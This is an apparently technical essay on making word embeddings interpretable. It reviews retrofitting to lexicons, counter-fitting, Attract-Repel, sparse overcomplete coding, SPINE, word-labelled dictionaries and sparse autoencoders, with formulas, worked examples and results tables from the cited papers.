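A good SEMCAT readability score is easy to get if nothing else matters. Using category averages more than doubles the score but badly distorts the cosine similarities between words. Using random words also raises it considerably, presumably because the words closest to any given word tend to be related.

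The collapse on similarity and analogies doesn't prove that the information is gone. A map from 300 dimensions to 300 has an inverse unless one of the averages is an exact combination of the others, which would be an unlikely coincidence. Şenel and colleagues do not report the rank of the matrix, but the sentiment result supports this view, because a classifier, unlike cosine similarity, can adjust to new coordinates. (The paper gives the GloVe baseline as 72.6% in two tables and 77.3% in a third, so the category averages either beat it or equal it.)

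A more likely cause is the overlap between the axes. An average over many words lies close to the average of the whole vocabulary, so all 300 axes probably point in roughly the same direction. If every pair of axes had a cosine of 0.5, for example, projection would stretch their shared direction about 17 times as much as any other, and most words would end up with similar vectors. The recovery formula would undo the stretching and restore the original word-similarity score of 0.552, provided the matrix can be inverted accurately.

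That condition can fail in practice even when the map is mathematically invertible. Three hundred random words would normally also give an invertible matrix, but sentiment accuracy fell to 51.8%, barely better than guessing. Many of those words were probably rare and had similar vectors, which would shrink some directions almost to zero. A classifier would need very large weights to use those directions, and the support vector machine that Şenel and colleagues trained penalises large weights.

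## What does retrofitting to a semantic lexicon move, and does it make dimensions readable?

Retrofitting moves words individually, unlike a rotation or an oblique map, which applies the same transformation to every word. It follows the links in a semantic lexicon, a resource that records synonyms and other related words. Afterwards, a word's nearest neighbours agree better with the lexicon, but the individual dimensions are no easier to read.

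### Half the old vector, half the neighbours

Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, treat the lexicon as a network with a set of links $E$. Word $i$ has the original vector $\hat{q}_i$ and a new vector $q_i$. They look for the new vectors that minimise

$$\Psi(Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\alpha_i\lVert q_i-\hat{q}_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{(i,j)\in E}\beta_{ij}\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2\Big]$$

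The first term penalises moving a word from its original position, and the second penalises distance between linked words. Without the first term, linked words would collapse onto a single point. Potts (2020) plots this case in a Stanford course notebook.

Setting the derivative for one word to zero gives an update for that word:

$$q_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i\hat{q}_i + \sum_{j}\beta_{ij}q_j}{\alpha_i + \sum_{j}\beta_{ij}}$$

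Faruqui and colleagues set $\alpha_i$ to 1 and $\beta_{ij}$ to 1 divided by the number of word $i$'s neighbours in the lexicon, so each update places the word halfway between its original vector and the mean of its neighbours' current vectors. They go through the vocabulary ten times, which takes about five seconds for 100,000 words.

Take two linked words at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The first round moves them to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.25, 0.75)$, the second to about $(0.63, 0.38)$ and $(0.31, 0.69)$, and they settle at $(2/3, 1/3)$ and $(1/3, 2/3)$. The distance between them falls to a third of what it was, and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. (The update counts each link once. If the sum in $\Psi$ counts it from both ends, the exact minimum is a fifth of the original distance.)

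With these weights, every new vector is a weighted average of original vectors. The averaging weights for a word can be found from a random walk that starts at that word. At each step, the walk has a one-half chance of stopping and otherwise moves to a random lexicon neighbour. The weight on each original vector is the probability that the walk stops at its word. In the example, the first word's new vector is 2/3 its own original vector and 1/3 the other word's. A word's own original vector always has a weight of at least one half, and the weights on other words' vectors shrink quickly with distance in the network.

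Epure, Salha and colleagues (2020) prove in *Modeling the Music Genre Perception across Language-Bound Cultures* that retrofitting converges to the same vectors regardless of the order in which it visits the words, provided that each connected part of the lexicon has at least one word with an original vector. Speer and Chin (2016), in *An Ensemble Method to Produce High-Quality Word Embeddings*, object that the result depends on this arbitrary order, but that can happen only if the procedure stops early. With the weights above, each round at least halves the largest remaining error, so ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of it.

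The original vectors can also be recovered. Once the updates have converged, $\hat{q}_i$ equals $2q_i$ minus the mean of the neighbours' new vectors. In the example, $2(2/3, 1/3) - (1/3, 2/3) = (1, 0)$. Recovering them requires the lexicon and the neighbours' new vectors, so a classifier cannot undo retrofitting by adjusting its weights, as it could undo an invertible linear map.

### Words outside the lexicon

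A word without links keeps its original vector, but its similarity to words that have moved still changes. Suppose a third word, missing from the lexicon, also lies at $(1, 0)$. Its cosine with the first word falls from 1 to 0.89, and its cosine with the second rises from 0 to 0.45. *What just happened?* (Hayes, 2019) gives the example of a lexicon that contains *view* but not *skyline*, and retrofitting changes the similarity of the two words even though the lexicon has no information about the pair.

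Most words in a large vocabulary have no links in the lexicon. *Post-Specialisation* (Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues, 2018) used over 650,000 synonym and antonym pairs, but these covered only 16.6% of the vocabulary of one skip-gram embedding. At that coverage, about 70% of all word pairs keep the same cosine because neither word moves. One word moves in 28% of pairs, and both move in 3%. But the same lexicon covered 93.7% of the words in SimLex-999, so a score on that benchmark mostly reflects the small part of the space that has changed.

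Jo and Choi (2018), in *Extrofitting*, list the nearest neighbours of a few words in GloVe before and after retrofitting to WordNet. Six of the ten nearest neighbours of *love* stayed the same. The spelling *soo* is not in the lexicon, and its cosine similarity with *sooo* stayed at 0.8394, but *damn* dropped out of the ten nearest neighbours of *soo*.

Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, found that retrofitting also tends to draw all vectors towards those of highly connected words such as *person*. This happens partly because the coin-toss walk often passes through such words. They correct for it by subtracting the average vector from each vector and scaling the result to length 1, which also changes the cosines between words that retrofitting had left alone.

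### Results depend on the lexicon

Faruqui and colleagues compared three lexicons. WordNet links words to their synonyms and, in the full version, to broader and narrower terms. The Paraphrase Database (PPDB) links words that share a translation in another language, such as *jailed* and *imprisoned*. FrameNet groups words that evoke the same type of situation. The table shows the change in score, in points, after retrofitting 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. The synonym test has 80 multiple-choice questions from an English exam, and MEN is a similarity list of 3,000 word pairs.

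| Test | GloVe | PPDB | WordNet synonyms | Full WordNet | FrameNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN similarity | 73.7 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +2.2 | −3.6 |
| RG-65 similarity | 76.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 | +7.5 | −1.0 |
| WordSim-353 | 60.5 | −1.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −5.3 |
| Synonym questions | 89.7 | +5.1 | +5.1 | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| Syntactic analogies | 67.0 | −0.4 | −12.4 | −8.4 | −7.0 |
| Film review sentiment | 79.6 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

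Retrofitting to full WordNet gives the largest gain on RG-65 but loses about 900 correct answers on syntactic analogies, while retrofitting to PPDB loses about 40. Faruqui and colleagues attribute the losses to the lexicons adding information about meaning when the test is about grammar. The word forms in each lexicon probably matter too. WordNet mainly lists dictionary forms, so *walk* moves towards its synonyms but *walked* does not, which changes the vector difference that the analogy test uses. PPDB also links inflected forms.

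The lexicon's links can be misleading. WordNet distinguishes the senses of a word, but the vectors do not, so retrofitting moves *dog* towards both *corgi* and *track* (*to dog* someone is to follow them). FrameNet groups *push* with *growth*. Hayes found and fixed a bug in the original code that had discarded about a third of the FrameNet data, but retrofitting to FrameNet still usually lowered the correlation with human ratings.

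The results changed when Hayes rescaled the human ratings to the range from 0 to 1 and calculated the root-mean-square error of the cosines. By this measure, all the lexicons appeared to help, even a very loose grouping that put *film* together with *DNA* and *meeting*. Retrofitting draws words together, so it can move many cosines closer to the ratings while making their order worse. Adding the same amount to every cosine could also reduce the error, so a lower error is weak evidence that the lexicon has improved the embedding.

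### The same lexicon during training and afterwards

Faruqui and colleagues also ran a rare controlled comparison between changing vectors after training and changing the training itself. They trained 100-dimensional vectors on 360 million words of news with a log-bilinear model, which predicts a word from the words around it, and used PPDB in three ways. The first added a penalty to the training objective for the distance between linked words. The second paused training at regular intervals to apply the retrofitting update. The third retrofitted the finished vectors. The table gives the change in points, with the penalty at the setting that generally worked best.

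| Test | No lexicon | Penalty in training | Update every 100M words | Every 50M | Every 25M | Retrofitting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN similarity | 58.0 | +0.7 | +3.8 | +3.4 | +0.5 | +5.7 |
| RG-65 similarity | 42.7 | +9.5 | +18.4 | +19.5 | +18.1 | +15.6 |
| WordSim-353 | 53.6 | +1.7 | +3.6 | +4.4 | +2.7 | +5.5 |
| Synonym questions | 66.7 | +2.6 | +12.0 | +18.6 | +21.3 | +18.6 |
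| Syntactic analogies | 31.5 | +1.9 | +4.8 | +0.6 | −3.7 | +14.7 |
| Film review sentiment | 72.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

Retrofitting after training did best on MEN, WordSim-353 and syntactic analogies, while updating vectors during training did best on RG-65, synonym questions and sentiment. The leads for updating during training were small and on small tests, with a difference of two synonym questions and about 18 of 1,821 sentiment sentences. Only the gap on syntactic analogies is large, at over a thousand questions. That advantage may not carry over to stronger embeddings, since GloVe started at 67.0% on the same test and did not improve when retrofitted to PPDB.

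Whether the lexicon is applied during or after training also determines which words it affects. Glavaš and Vulić (2018), in *Explicit Retrofitting of Distributional Word Vectors*, note that a lexicon used during training influences every word, because unlisted words share an objective with listed ones. Training on the corpus can also pull linked words apart again after each update. Faruqui and colleagues report only benchmark scores, so their comparison doesn't show which timing preserves more of the neighbours that words have in embeddings trained without the lexicon.

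In a second comparison, they ran Mo Yu and Mark Dredze's joint training method with the same corpus and lexicon. Its vectors scored below ordinary word2vec vectors on five of six tests, while retrofitting the word2vec vectors raised all six scores. Vulić and colleagues state more generally that joint training performs worse than changing finished vectors. The log-bilinear results support this for joint training that adds a penalty to the objective, but not for joint training that uses periodic updates.

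### Pushing antonyms apart

Retrofitting only pulls words together, which doesn't help with antonyms. *Expensive* and *inexpensive* occur in nearly the same contexts, so ordinary training gives them similar vectors. Counter-fitting, from Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, minimises the sum of three penalties. With $d$ as cosine distance, the first applies when antonyms are less than 1 apart, and the second grows with the distance between synonyms. The third is meant to preserve the original space:

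$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\max\big(0,\; d(v'_i,v'_j)-d(v_i,v_j)\big)$$

Here $v_i$ and $v'_i$ are the old and new vectors of word $i$, and $N(i)$ contains the words that were originally within a distance of 0.2 of it, that is, a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

This term preserves much less than the Gram matrix. It penalises close neighbours for moving apart, but not for moving closer together, and it doesn't prevent distant words from becoming neighbours. Many words may have no protected neighbours at all. In the GloVe vectors that Jo and Choi list, the nearest neighbour of *love* has a cosine of only 0.77. Mrkšić and colleagues found that radii from 0.2 to 0.4 made little difference to the quality of the results. They printed these neighbours for GloVe:

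| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *east* | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| *expensive* | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| *British* | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

*Expensive* kept three of its five neighbours, *British* kept one, and *east* kept none. These examples were chosen to show the effect, not sampled at random, but the new lists are clearly better for finding synonyms and worse for finding other compass points. The SimLex-999 correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 for retrofitting.

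Attract-Repel, which Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, takes other words into account when it moves a pair. It processes pairs in small batches and compares each synonym pair $(x_l, x_r)$ with the word $t_l$ in the batch that is closest to $x_l$. All vectors have length 1, and the penalty is

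$$\max\big(0,\; 0.6 + x_l\cdot t_l - x_l\cdot x_r\big)$$

with the same again for $x_r$. If the synonyms have a cosine of 0.7 and $t_l$ has a cosine of 0.5 with $x_l$, the penalty is 0.4. The method can reduce it by pulling the synonyms together or by pushing $t_l$ away. For antonyms, the comparison is with the farthest word in the batch.

A last term penalises each vector's distance from its original position, with a weight of only $10^{-9}$. A word that moves a distance of 1 adds a billionth to the loss, compared with 0.4 for the synonym pair above. In practice, movement is probably limited because pairs stop moving once they meet the margin and training ends after five passes.

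An experiment with random starting vectors shows that a high score is weak evidence about the original space. The scores are correlations with a re-rated version of SimLex-999.

| Starting vectors | Before | English lexicon | With links from three more languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

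With the full set of links, random vectors do as well as vectors trained on Wikipedia. The lexicon alone can therefore produce a score twice that of an ordinary embedding, even when there is no original space to preserve.

### Extending the change to unlisted words

Post-specialisation, the method of Vulić and colleagues, starts from the output of Attract-Repel. Each word in the lexicon now has an old and a new vector, and a neural network is trained on these pairs to predict the new vector from the old one. The network then moves the words outside the lexicon. To test it, Vulić and colleagues removed from the lexicon every word pair that contained a word from their two benchmarks. The SimLex-999 correlation for GloVe still rose from 0.408 to 0.603. A linear map trained in the same way reached 0.548, so a change of axes captures only part of the shift. A later version, in *Adversarial Propagation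 and Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer of Word Vector Specialization* (2018), adds a second network that is trained to distinguish predicted vectors from real Attract-Repel ones.

Explicit retrofitting, from Glavaš and Vulić, skips the first stage and trains a network directly on target distances. The simpler version aims for a cosine distance of 0 between synonyms and 2 between antonyms, while keeping each word at its original distance from its four nearest neighbours. This raised the SimLex-999 correlation from 0.407 to 0.483, with no benchmark words in the lexicon. A second version sets targets for the differences between distances instead, so synonyms only have to be closer than the neighbours by a set amount. This version is less strict about preserving the original distances, and it reached 0.582.

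Both versions also penalise the distance between a word's old and new vectors. Glavaš and Vulić report that a weight below 0.3 on this penalty distorts the original space too much, and that a higher weight weakens the effect of the lexicon. They judge this by benchmark scores, without measuring distances or neighbours.

Broader coverage helps in practical use. In a test of replacing difficult words with simpler ones, the share of correct replacements with GloVe was 66.0% for the original vectors, 67.6% for Attract-Repel and 73.8% for explicit retrofitting. However, explicit retrofitting also changes the 70% of word pairs that a local method leaves untouched.

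Jo and Choi's extrofitting uses a linear projection, so it also changes the vectors of words missing from the lexicon. It first adds a coordinate to each vector, set to the average of the word's other coordinates, and gives synonyms a shared value there. It then applies linear discriminant analysis to find directions that separate the sets of synonyms from one another, and returns the vectors to their original number of dimensions. This shrinks the directions in which synonyms differ, much as POLAR shrinks those in which antonyms differ.

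With 300-dimensional GloVe and full WordNet, extrofitting scored higher than retrofitting on MEN (0.789 against 0.768) but lower on SimLex-999 (0.435 against 0.470). *Love* kept only three of its ten nearest neighbours, and its cosine with *loved* fell from 0.77 to 0.60. On word2vec vectors, the WordSim-353 score fell with every lexicon, and Jo and Choi acknowledge that the method can distort well-established embeddings.

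### Why no axis gains a meaning

Let $X$ be the table of original vectors, with one word per row. A linear map multiplies $X$ on the right and mixes its columns, the dimensions. Retrofitting multiplies it on the left, by a table $M$ of the weights from the coin-toss walk, and mixes its rows, the words. For any rotation $R$,

$$M(XR) = (MX)R$$

Rotating the vectors and then retrofitting them gives the same result as retrofitting first, so retrofitting doesn't favour the 300 directions that happen to be the axes. The objectives of counter-fitting, Attract-Repel and explicit retrofitting don't favour any axis either, because they depend only on distances and angles. Extrofitting does compute new axes, but they separate thousands of synonym groups at once, so no axis stands for a particular group.

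Retrofitting could still make a dimension's top words look slightly more coherent. It gives linked words similar values on every coordinate, so if *expensive* is near the top of a dimension, *costly* is likely to be there too. Faruqui and colleagues did not test for this effect. Even if it occurs, a few pairs of synonyms among otherwise unrelated words would not give the dimension a theme.

A retrofitted space is interpretable in a different sense, which is that a reader can look up which lexicon links moved two words closer together and calculate how much each word contributed. To get readable axes as well, one can rotate the retrofitted vectors, which keeps all the new distances, or use a training method that assigns the lexicon's concepts to individual dimensions.

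## What is lost when finished dense vectors are rewritten as sparse ones?

Rotating 300-dimensional vectors yields only 300 axes, and almost every word keeps a non-zero value on all of them. Sparse recoding instead creates hundreds or thousands of new dimensions and gives each word non-zero values on only a small share of them. But it only approximates the original vectors, and the cosines between the new vectors can be quite different from the original ones even when the approximation is good.

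### A dictionary and a code for each word

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, a paper that shares three of its authors with the one on retrofitting, describe each word vector as a mixture of vectors from a shared dictionary. The dictionary $D$ might hold 3,000 vectors of 300 numbers each, one per column. Word $i$ has a code $a_i$, a list of 3,000 amounts that gives the share of each dictionary vector in the mixture. The product $Da_i$ is the reconstructed vector, which should be close to the original vector $x_i$. The method looks for the dictionary and all the codes together by minimising

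$$\sum_{i=1}^{V}\lVert x_i - Da_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{V}\lVert a_i\rVert_1 \;+\; \tau\lVert D\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of all code entries, and it produces the zeros. This penalty grows by $\lambda$ per unit as an entry moves away from zero, even when the entry is tiny, so the entry stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the error faster than that. A penalty on squared entries would be close to zero for small values and would leave many of them in place.

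The third term keeps the dictionary vectors short. Without it, the method could multiply the dictionary by 10 and divide every code by 10, which would cut the penalty on the codes by 90% without changing the reconstructed vectors or making any code sparser. Faruqui and colleagues chose $\tau$ so that the dictionary vectors had a length of about 1. Other versions of the method cap the length at 1.

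The codes become the new word vectors. Faruqui and colleagues expanded GloVe vectors, and skip-gram vectors trained on Google News, from 300 to 3,000 dimensions. The new vectors were 91% and 92% zeros, respectively. That leaves about 270 and 240 non-zero entries per word, so a word's full description is hardly shorter than before.

### The codes and the reconstructed vectors have different geometries

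Recoding creates two spaces. People read the codes and usually compare words by the cosines between them. The reconstructed vectors approximate the original space, and their dot products are

$$(Da_i)\cdot(Da_j) = a_i^{T}(D^{T}D)\,a_j$$

The dot product of two reconstructed vectors equals the dot product of their codes, $a_i \cdot a_j$, for all codes only if the dictionary vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, which is impossible for 3,000 vectors in 300 dimensions.

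A small dictionary shows how far apart the two can be. The earlier examples used three words, $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = (0, 1)$. A fourth word, $e = (0.95, 0.32)$, lies halfway between $a$ and $b$. The dictionary consists of three vectors equal to $a$, $b$ and $c$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best codes are $(0.9, 0, 0)$ for $a$, $(0, 0.9, 0)$ for $b$, $(0, 0, 0.9)$ for $c$ and $(0.47, 0.47, 0)$ for $e$.

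| Pair | Original cosine | Reconstructed vectors | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| *b* and *c* | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| *a* and *e* | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| *c* and *e* | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

The reconstructed vectors point in exactly the right directions but are about 10% too short, because the penalty shrinks every code. The codes are easy to read, yet the cosine between the codes for $a$ and $b$ is zero. As with oblique axes, the codes are mixture coordinates, but here there are more axes than the space has dimensions.

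Reconstruction can also lose small differences between words. A word at $(0.998, -0.06)$ would get practically the same code as $a$, because correcting the difference would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error.

In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2021) measured the two losses separately, using 300-dimensional fastText vectors and a dictionary of actual word vectors. The table gives accuracy on the standard analogy test.

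| Version | Non-zero entries per word | Reconstructed vectors | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 127 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Strong penalty | 20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The original vectors scored 0.88. With the weak penalty, 5 points of the loss come from reconstruction error and another 33 from comparing the sparse codes instead of the reconstructed vectors. With only 20 entries per word, most of the loss comes from poor reconstruction.

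Templeton warns that sparse coding can give similar vectors very different codes. This is most likely when the dictionary contains near-duplicates. For example, if two dictionary vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and two words each match a different one, the words' codes have a cosine similarity of 0.

When the penalty is weak, anyone who keeps the dictionary can avoid the larger of the two losses by using the codes for interpretation but calculating similarities from $Da_i$. However, those similarities include cross-terms between dimensions, as with oblique axes.

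### Better classification from less information

Faruqui and colleagues tested the codes themselves on SimLex-999 and six classification tasks. They left out WordSim-353 because they had used it to choose $\lambda$ and the number of dimensions. Here are five of the seven results, with SimLex-999 as a correlation and the rest as percentages correct:

| Test | GloVe | Sparse GloVe | Skip-gram | Sparse skip-gram |
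|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.369 | 0.389 | 0.436 | 0.417 |
| Film review sentiment | 77.7 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| Type of question | 76.2 | 81.5 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| IBM or Mac newsgroup | 79.7 | 87.0 | 80.2 | 84.5 |
| Noun phrase structure | 77.9 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |

The similarity score rose for GloVe and fell for skip-gram. Classification improved on all six tasks, as it did for two other embeddings.

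The sparse codes are calculated from the dense vectors, so they can't contain new information about words. Their advantage must come from how they represent the information already in the dense vectors. Five of the six tasks average the vectors of all the words in a text. It is harder to tell which words were in the text from an average of 300 numbers than from an average over 3,000 mostly empty dimensions. With one dimension per word, the average would be a complete word count. The noun phrase task instead joins three word vectors end to end, and its gain probably comes from the larger number of weights the classifier can adjust.

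Templeton's classification results support this explanation. On film reviews, the original fastText vectors scored 85.4%, the weak-penalty codes 87.5% and the vectors reconstructed from those codes 85.1%. On question types, the scores were 84.2%, 86.2% and 81.4%. Reconstruction is a linear map of the codes, so any linear classifier for the reconstructed vectors has an exact equivalent for the codes. The reconstructed vectors' lower scores show that recoding lost something useful, but the codes' greater length more than made up for the loss.

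Faruqui and colleagues also made binary vectors by requiring non-negative codes and then replacing every non-zero entry with 1. (Their formula also requires a non-negative dictionary, but the text constrains only the codes, and a non-negative dictionary could not reproduce the negative coordinates of dense vectors.) Averaged over all embeddings and tests, the binary vectors scored 0.6 points higher than the ordinary codes. For these tasks, it apparently matters which dimensions a word uses but not how strongly. The dictionary is essential, though, since turning the original coordinates directly into zeros and ones according to their sign lowered the average by 2 points.

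To test readability, Faruqui and colleagues gave three judges 100 word intrusion questions for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones, each with four top words and one intruder. Accuracy rose from 57% with the dense vectors to 71% with the sparse ones, against 20% for guessing, and agreement between the judges rose from 70% to 77%. (The paper's text mistakenly gives the accuracy figures as agreement.) The questions covered only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each of four embeddings, so the result may not hold for the other dimensions. The paper gives no separate figures for GloVe or skip-gram.

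### SPINE trades accuracy of reconstruction for coherence

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, replaced the search for codes with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. The network turns a 300-dimensional word vector into 1,000 values and then back into 300. The 1,000 values in the middle are the new word vector:

$$z_i = f(x_iW_e + b_e), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = z_iW_o + b_o$$

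The function $f$ replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. All codes are therefore non-negative, so the cosine between two codes cannot be negative. The denoising autoencoder adds random noise to its input during training so that it learns features that survive small disturbances.

Training minimises the sum of three losses, which ended up with equal weights:

- The reconstruction loss is the average of $\lVert x_i - \tilde{x}_i\rVert^2$ over all words.
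- The average sparsity loss is $\sum_h \max(0,\, \rho_h - 0.15)^2$, where $\rho_h$ is the average value of dimension $h$ over the vocabulary. It penalises dimensions whose average is above 0.15.
- The partial sparsity loss is the average over words of $\sum_h z_{ih}(1 - z_{ih})$. It is zero only if every value is exactly 0 or 1.

The second loss limits only a dimension's average value, so the third, the partial sparsity loss, penalizes values between 0 and 1. If 100 words all have the value 0.15 on a dimension, the average is acceptable but no value is zero, and the partial sparsity loss is 0.1275. If 15 words have the value 1 and 85 have the value 0, the average is the same but the partial sparsity loss is 0. At a similar reconstruction error, adding this loss made the GloVe codes 22% sparser and the word2vec codes 67% sparser.

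Subramanian and colleagues chose their settings using an automatic score of how coherent each dimension's top words are. They found that the most coherent dimensions came with high reconstruction error and poor results on practical tasks, so they set an upper limit on the error and chose the most coherent version within it. Using 2,000 or more dimensions improved coherence but made results on the practical tasks much worse, while using 500 reduced coherence.

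The human test used 300 randomly chosen dimensions from each sparse embedding and all 300 from each original one. Three online workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The comparison includes the method of Faruqui and colleagues, cut to 1,000 dimensions to match. All figures are percentages except WordSim-353, which is a correlation.

| Test | GloVe | Sparse coding | SPINE | word2vec | Sparse coding | SPINE |
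|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.648 | 0.684 | 0.637 | 0.628 |
| Film review sentiment | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| Type of question | 82.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Noun phrase structure | 73.1 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |

SPINE's dimensions are far easier to interpret than the original ones, on which people do barely better than guessing. Converting the vectors to SPINE lowered similarity scores by 0.02 for GloVe and 0.056 for word2vec. Classification improved on all six tasks for GloVe but on only three of six for word2vec, so the general claim that SPINE outperforms the original embeddings is too strong.

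Subramanian and colleagues credit the gain in readability to the greater expressiveness of neural networks, but this is doubtful because SPINE, like sparse coding, rebuilds each word as a weighted sum of fixed vectors. In SPINE, these are the rows of $W_o$, and a constant is added to the sum. SPINE differs from sparse coding in its losses and in how it calculates the codes. Its settings were also chosen for coherence, which the intrusion test measures, whereas those for sparse coding were chosen using a word similarity test.

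### Dictionaries made of words

With a learned dictionary, someone has to look at the top words of each dimension and guess its theme. Templeton avoids this by fixing the dictionary in advance. The method keeps about 11,000 nouns, verbs and adjectives from the 30,000 most frequent words, then picks 3,000 of them one at a time, favouring words that are similar to many others but not to those already chosen. Each dimension has its word as a label, and only the codes have to be calculated.

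Early trials showed that grammatical information spread over many of the labels. Templeton therefore added 11 vectors for grammar, such as the average of all nouns and the average difference between present and past tense, and removed these directions from the 3,000 word vectors. One randomly chosen result begins

$$\textit{carbon} = 0.79\,\textit{nitrogen} + 0.30\,\textit{fossil} + 0.13\,\textit{wood} + 0.11\,\textit{global} + 0.10\,\textit{atoms} + \dots$$

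The full equation has 20 terms, of which 11 are for grammar. Other equations are less convincing. *Tornado* contains 0.72 of *hurricane* but also 0.23 of *tractor*, and *autistic* contains −0.25 of *papal*. A dimension's label can also mislead. In a classifier for film reviews, the dimension labelled *shall* counted towards a positive verdict, which makes little sense from the label alone. Its top words are *henceforth*, *herein*, *hereafter*, *thereof* and *hereby*, which show that the dimension stands for a formal tone.

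In Templeton's word intrusion test, people found the intruder 31% of the time for fastText, 77% for a learned dictionary, 80% for the word dictionary and 84% for the word dictionary when they also saw the label. The word dictionary's 3-point lead without labels is within the margin of error, so its benefit comes from the labels. The 77% for a learned dictionary is much higher than the 28% and 42% in the SPINE study. Templeton used 3,000 dimensions instead of 1,000, a different embedding and only lowercase words from the 20,000 most frequent, any of which could have made the questions easier.

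Fixing the dictionary in advance gives up the best possible reconstruction of the original vectors. *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings* (Balogh, Berend and colleagues, 2020) compared three dictionaries of 1,000 vectors for the same 300-dimensional GloVe embedding, with the same penalty on the codes. One was learned, one consisted of the centres of 1,000 word clusters, and one consisted of the vectors of actual words, chosen to be as close to perpendicular as possible.

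| Dictionary | Non-zero entries per word | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 53 | 2,735 |
| Cluster centres | 19 | 3,287 |
| Actual words | 60 | 2,972 |

The word dictionary has a 9% larger error than the learned dictionary, even though its codes use more entries. Templeton also found only a minor increase in error. The cluster centres give the shortest codes and the worst reconstruction.

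### Checking dimensions against a knowledge base

Balogh and colleagues built these dictionaries to find out whether sparse dimensions correspond to concepts that people have written down independently. They used ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as *lemon* having the property *sour*. A concept like *sour* then has a list of words linked to it, and a dimension has a list of words with non-zero values. The match between concept $c$ and dimension $b$ is

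$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{\ln\dfrac{P(c,b)}{P(c)\,P(b)}}{-\ln P(c,b)}\right)$$

where $P(c)$ and $P(b)$ are the shares of words on each list and $P(c,b)$ is the share on both. The result is 0 if the lists overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 if they are identical. Each dimension gets the best-matching concept as its label.

To check the labels, Balogh and colleagues held out 40% of each concept's words. With the learned dictionary, an average of 50% of these words had a non-zero value on a dimension labelled with their concept. An average dimension is non-zero for only about 5% of the vocabulary, though some concepts had several dimensions, which gave their words more chances to match. Precision was much lower because many of a dimension's strongest words had no recorded link to its label, partly due to gaps in ConceptNet. For example, one dimension labelled *car* had *tesla*, *roadster*,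 *musk*, *electric* and *volt* at the top, but ConceptNet linked only some of them to cars. Other labels were wrong, such as *Greek mythology* for the opera-related words *porgy*, *tchaikovsky*, *bluebeard*, *falstaff* and *ariadne*.

A second test, which used no labels, compared the ten strongest words of each dimension with ten random words whose value in that dimension was zero. It counted how many ConceptNet links separate the words within each group. The strongest words were closer together in 66% of dimensions for the learned dictionary, 67% for cluster centres and 73% for actual words. The random words were closer together in 24% to 30% of dimensions, such as dimension 609 of the learned dictionary, whose strongest words include *contiguity*, *plume*, *maghreb* and *tchaikovsky*.

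Most sparse dimensions have some recognisable content, but a sizeable minority do not. Balogh and colleagues did not run the same tests on dense GloVe, so their results don't show how much of that content comes from the recoding.

### Sparse autoencoders on text embeddings

*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) applies the same idea to embeddings of whole texts. It recodes the output of SimLM, a search model that turns each passage or query into 768 numbers. The paper's sparse autoencoder has 24,576 features and was trained on 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. It keeps only the largest values, an average of $k$ per text, and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty on the size of the codes.

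The search score below is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, counting only the top ten results. In the intrusion test, a language model had to find the one passage out of ten that did not activate a feature.

| Measure | Original | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance lost in reconstruction | – | 19% | 11% |
| Search with reconstructed vectors | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.371 |
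| Search with codes, dot product | – | 0.274 | 0.316 |
| Search with codes, rare features weighted up | – | 0.343 | 0.368 |
| Intrusion test | 46% | 86% | 76% |

As with words, longer codes reconstruct the embedding better, but their features are harder to interpret. Comparing codes by dot product loses another 0.05 on top of the reconstruction loss.

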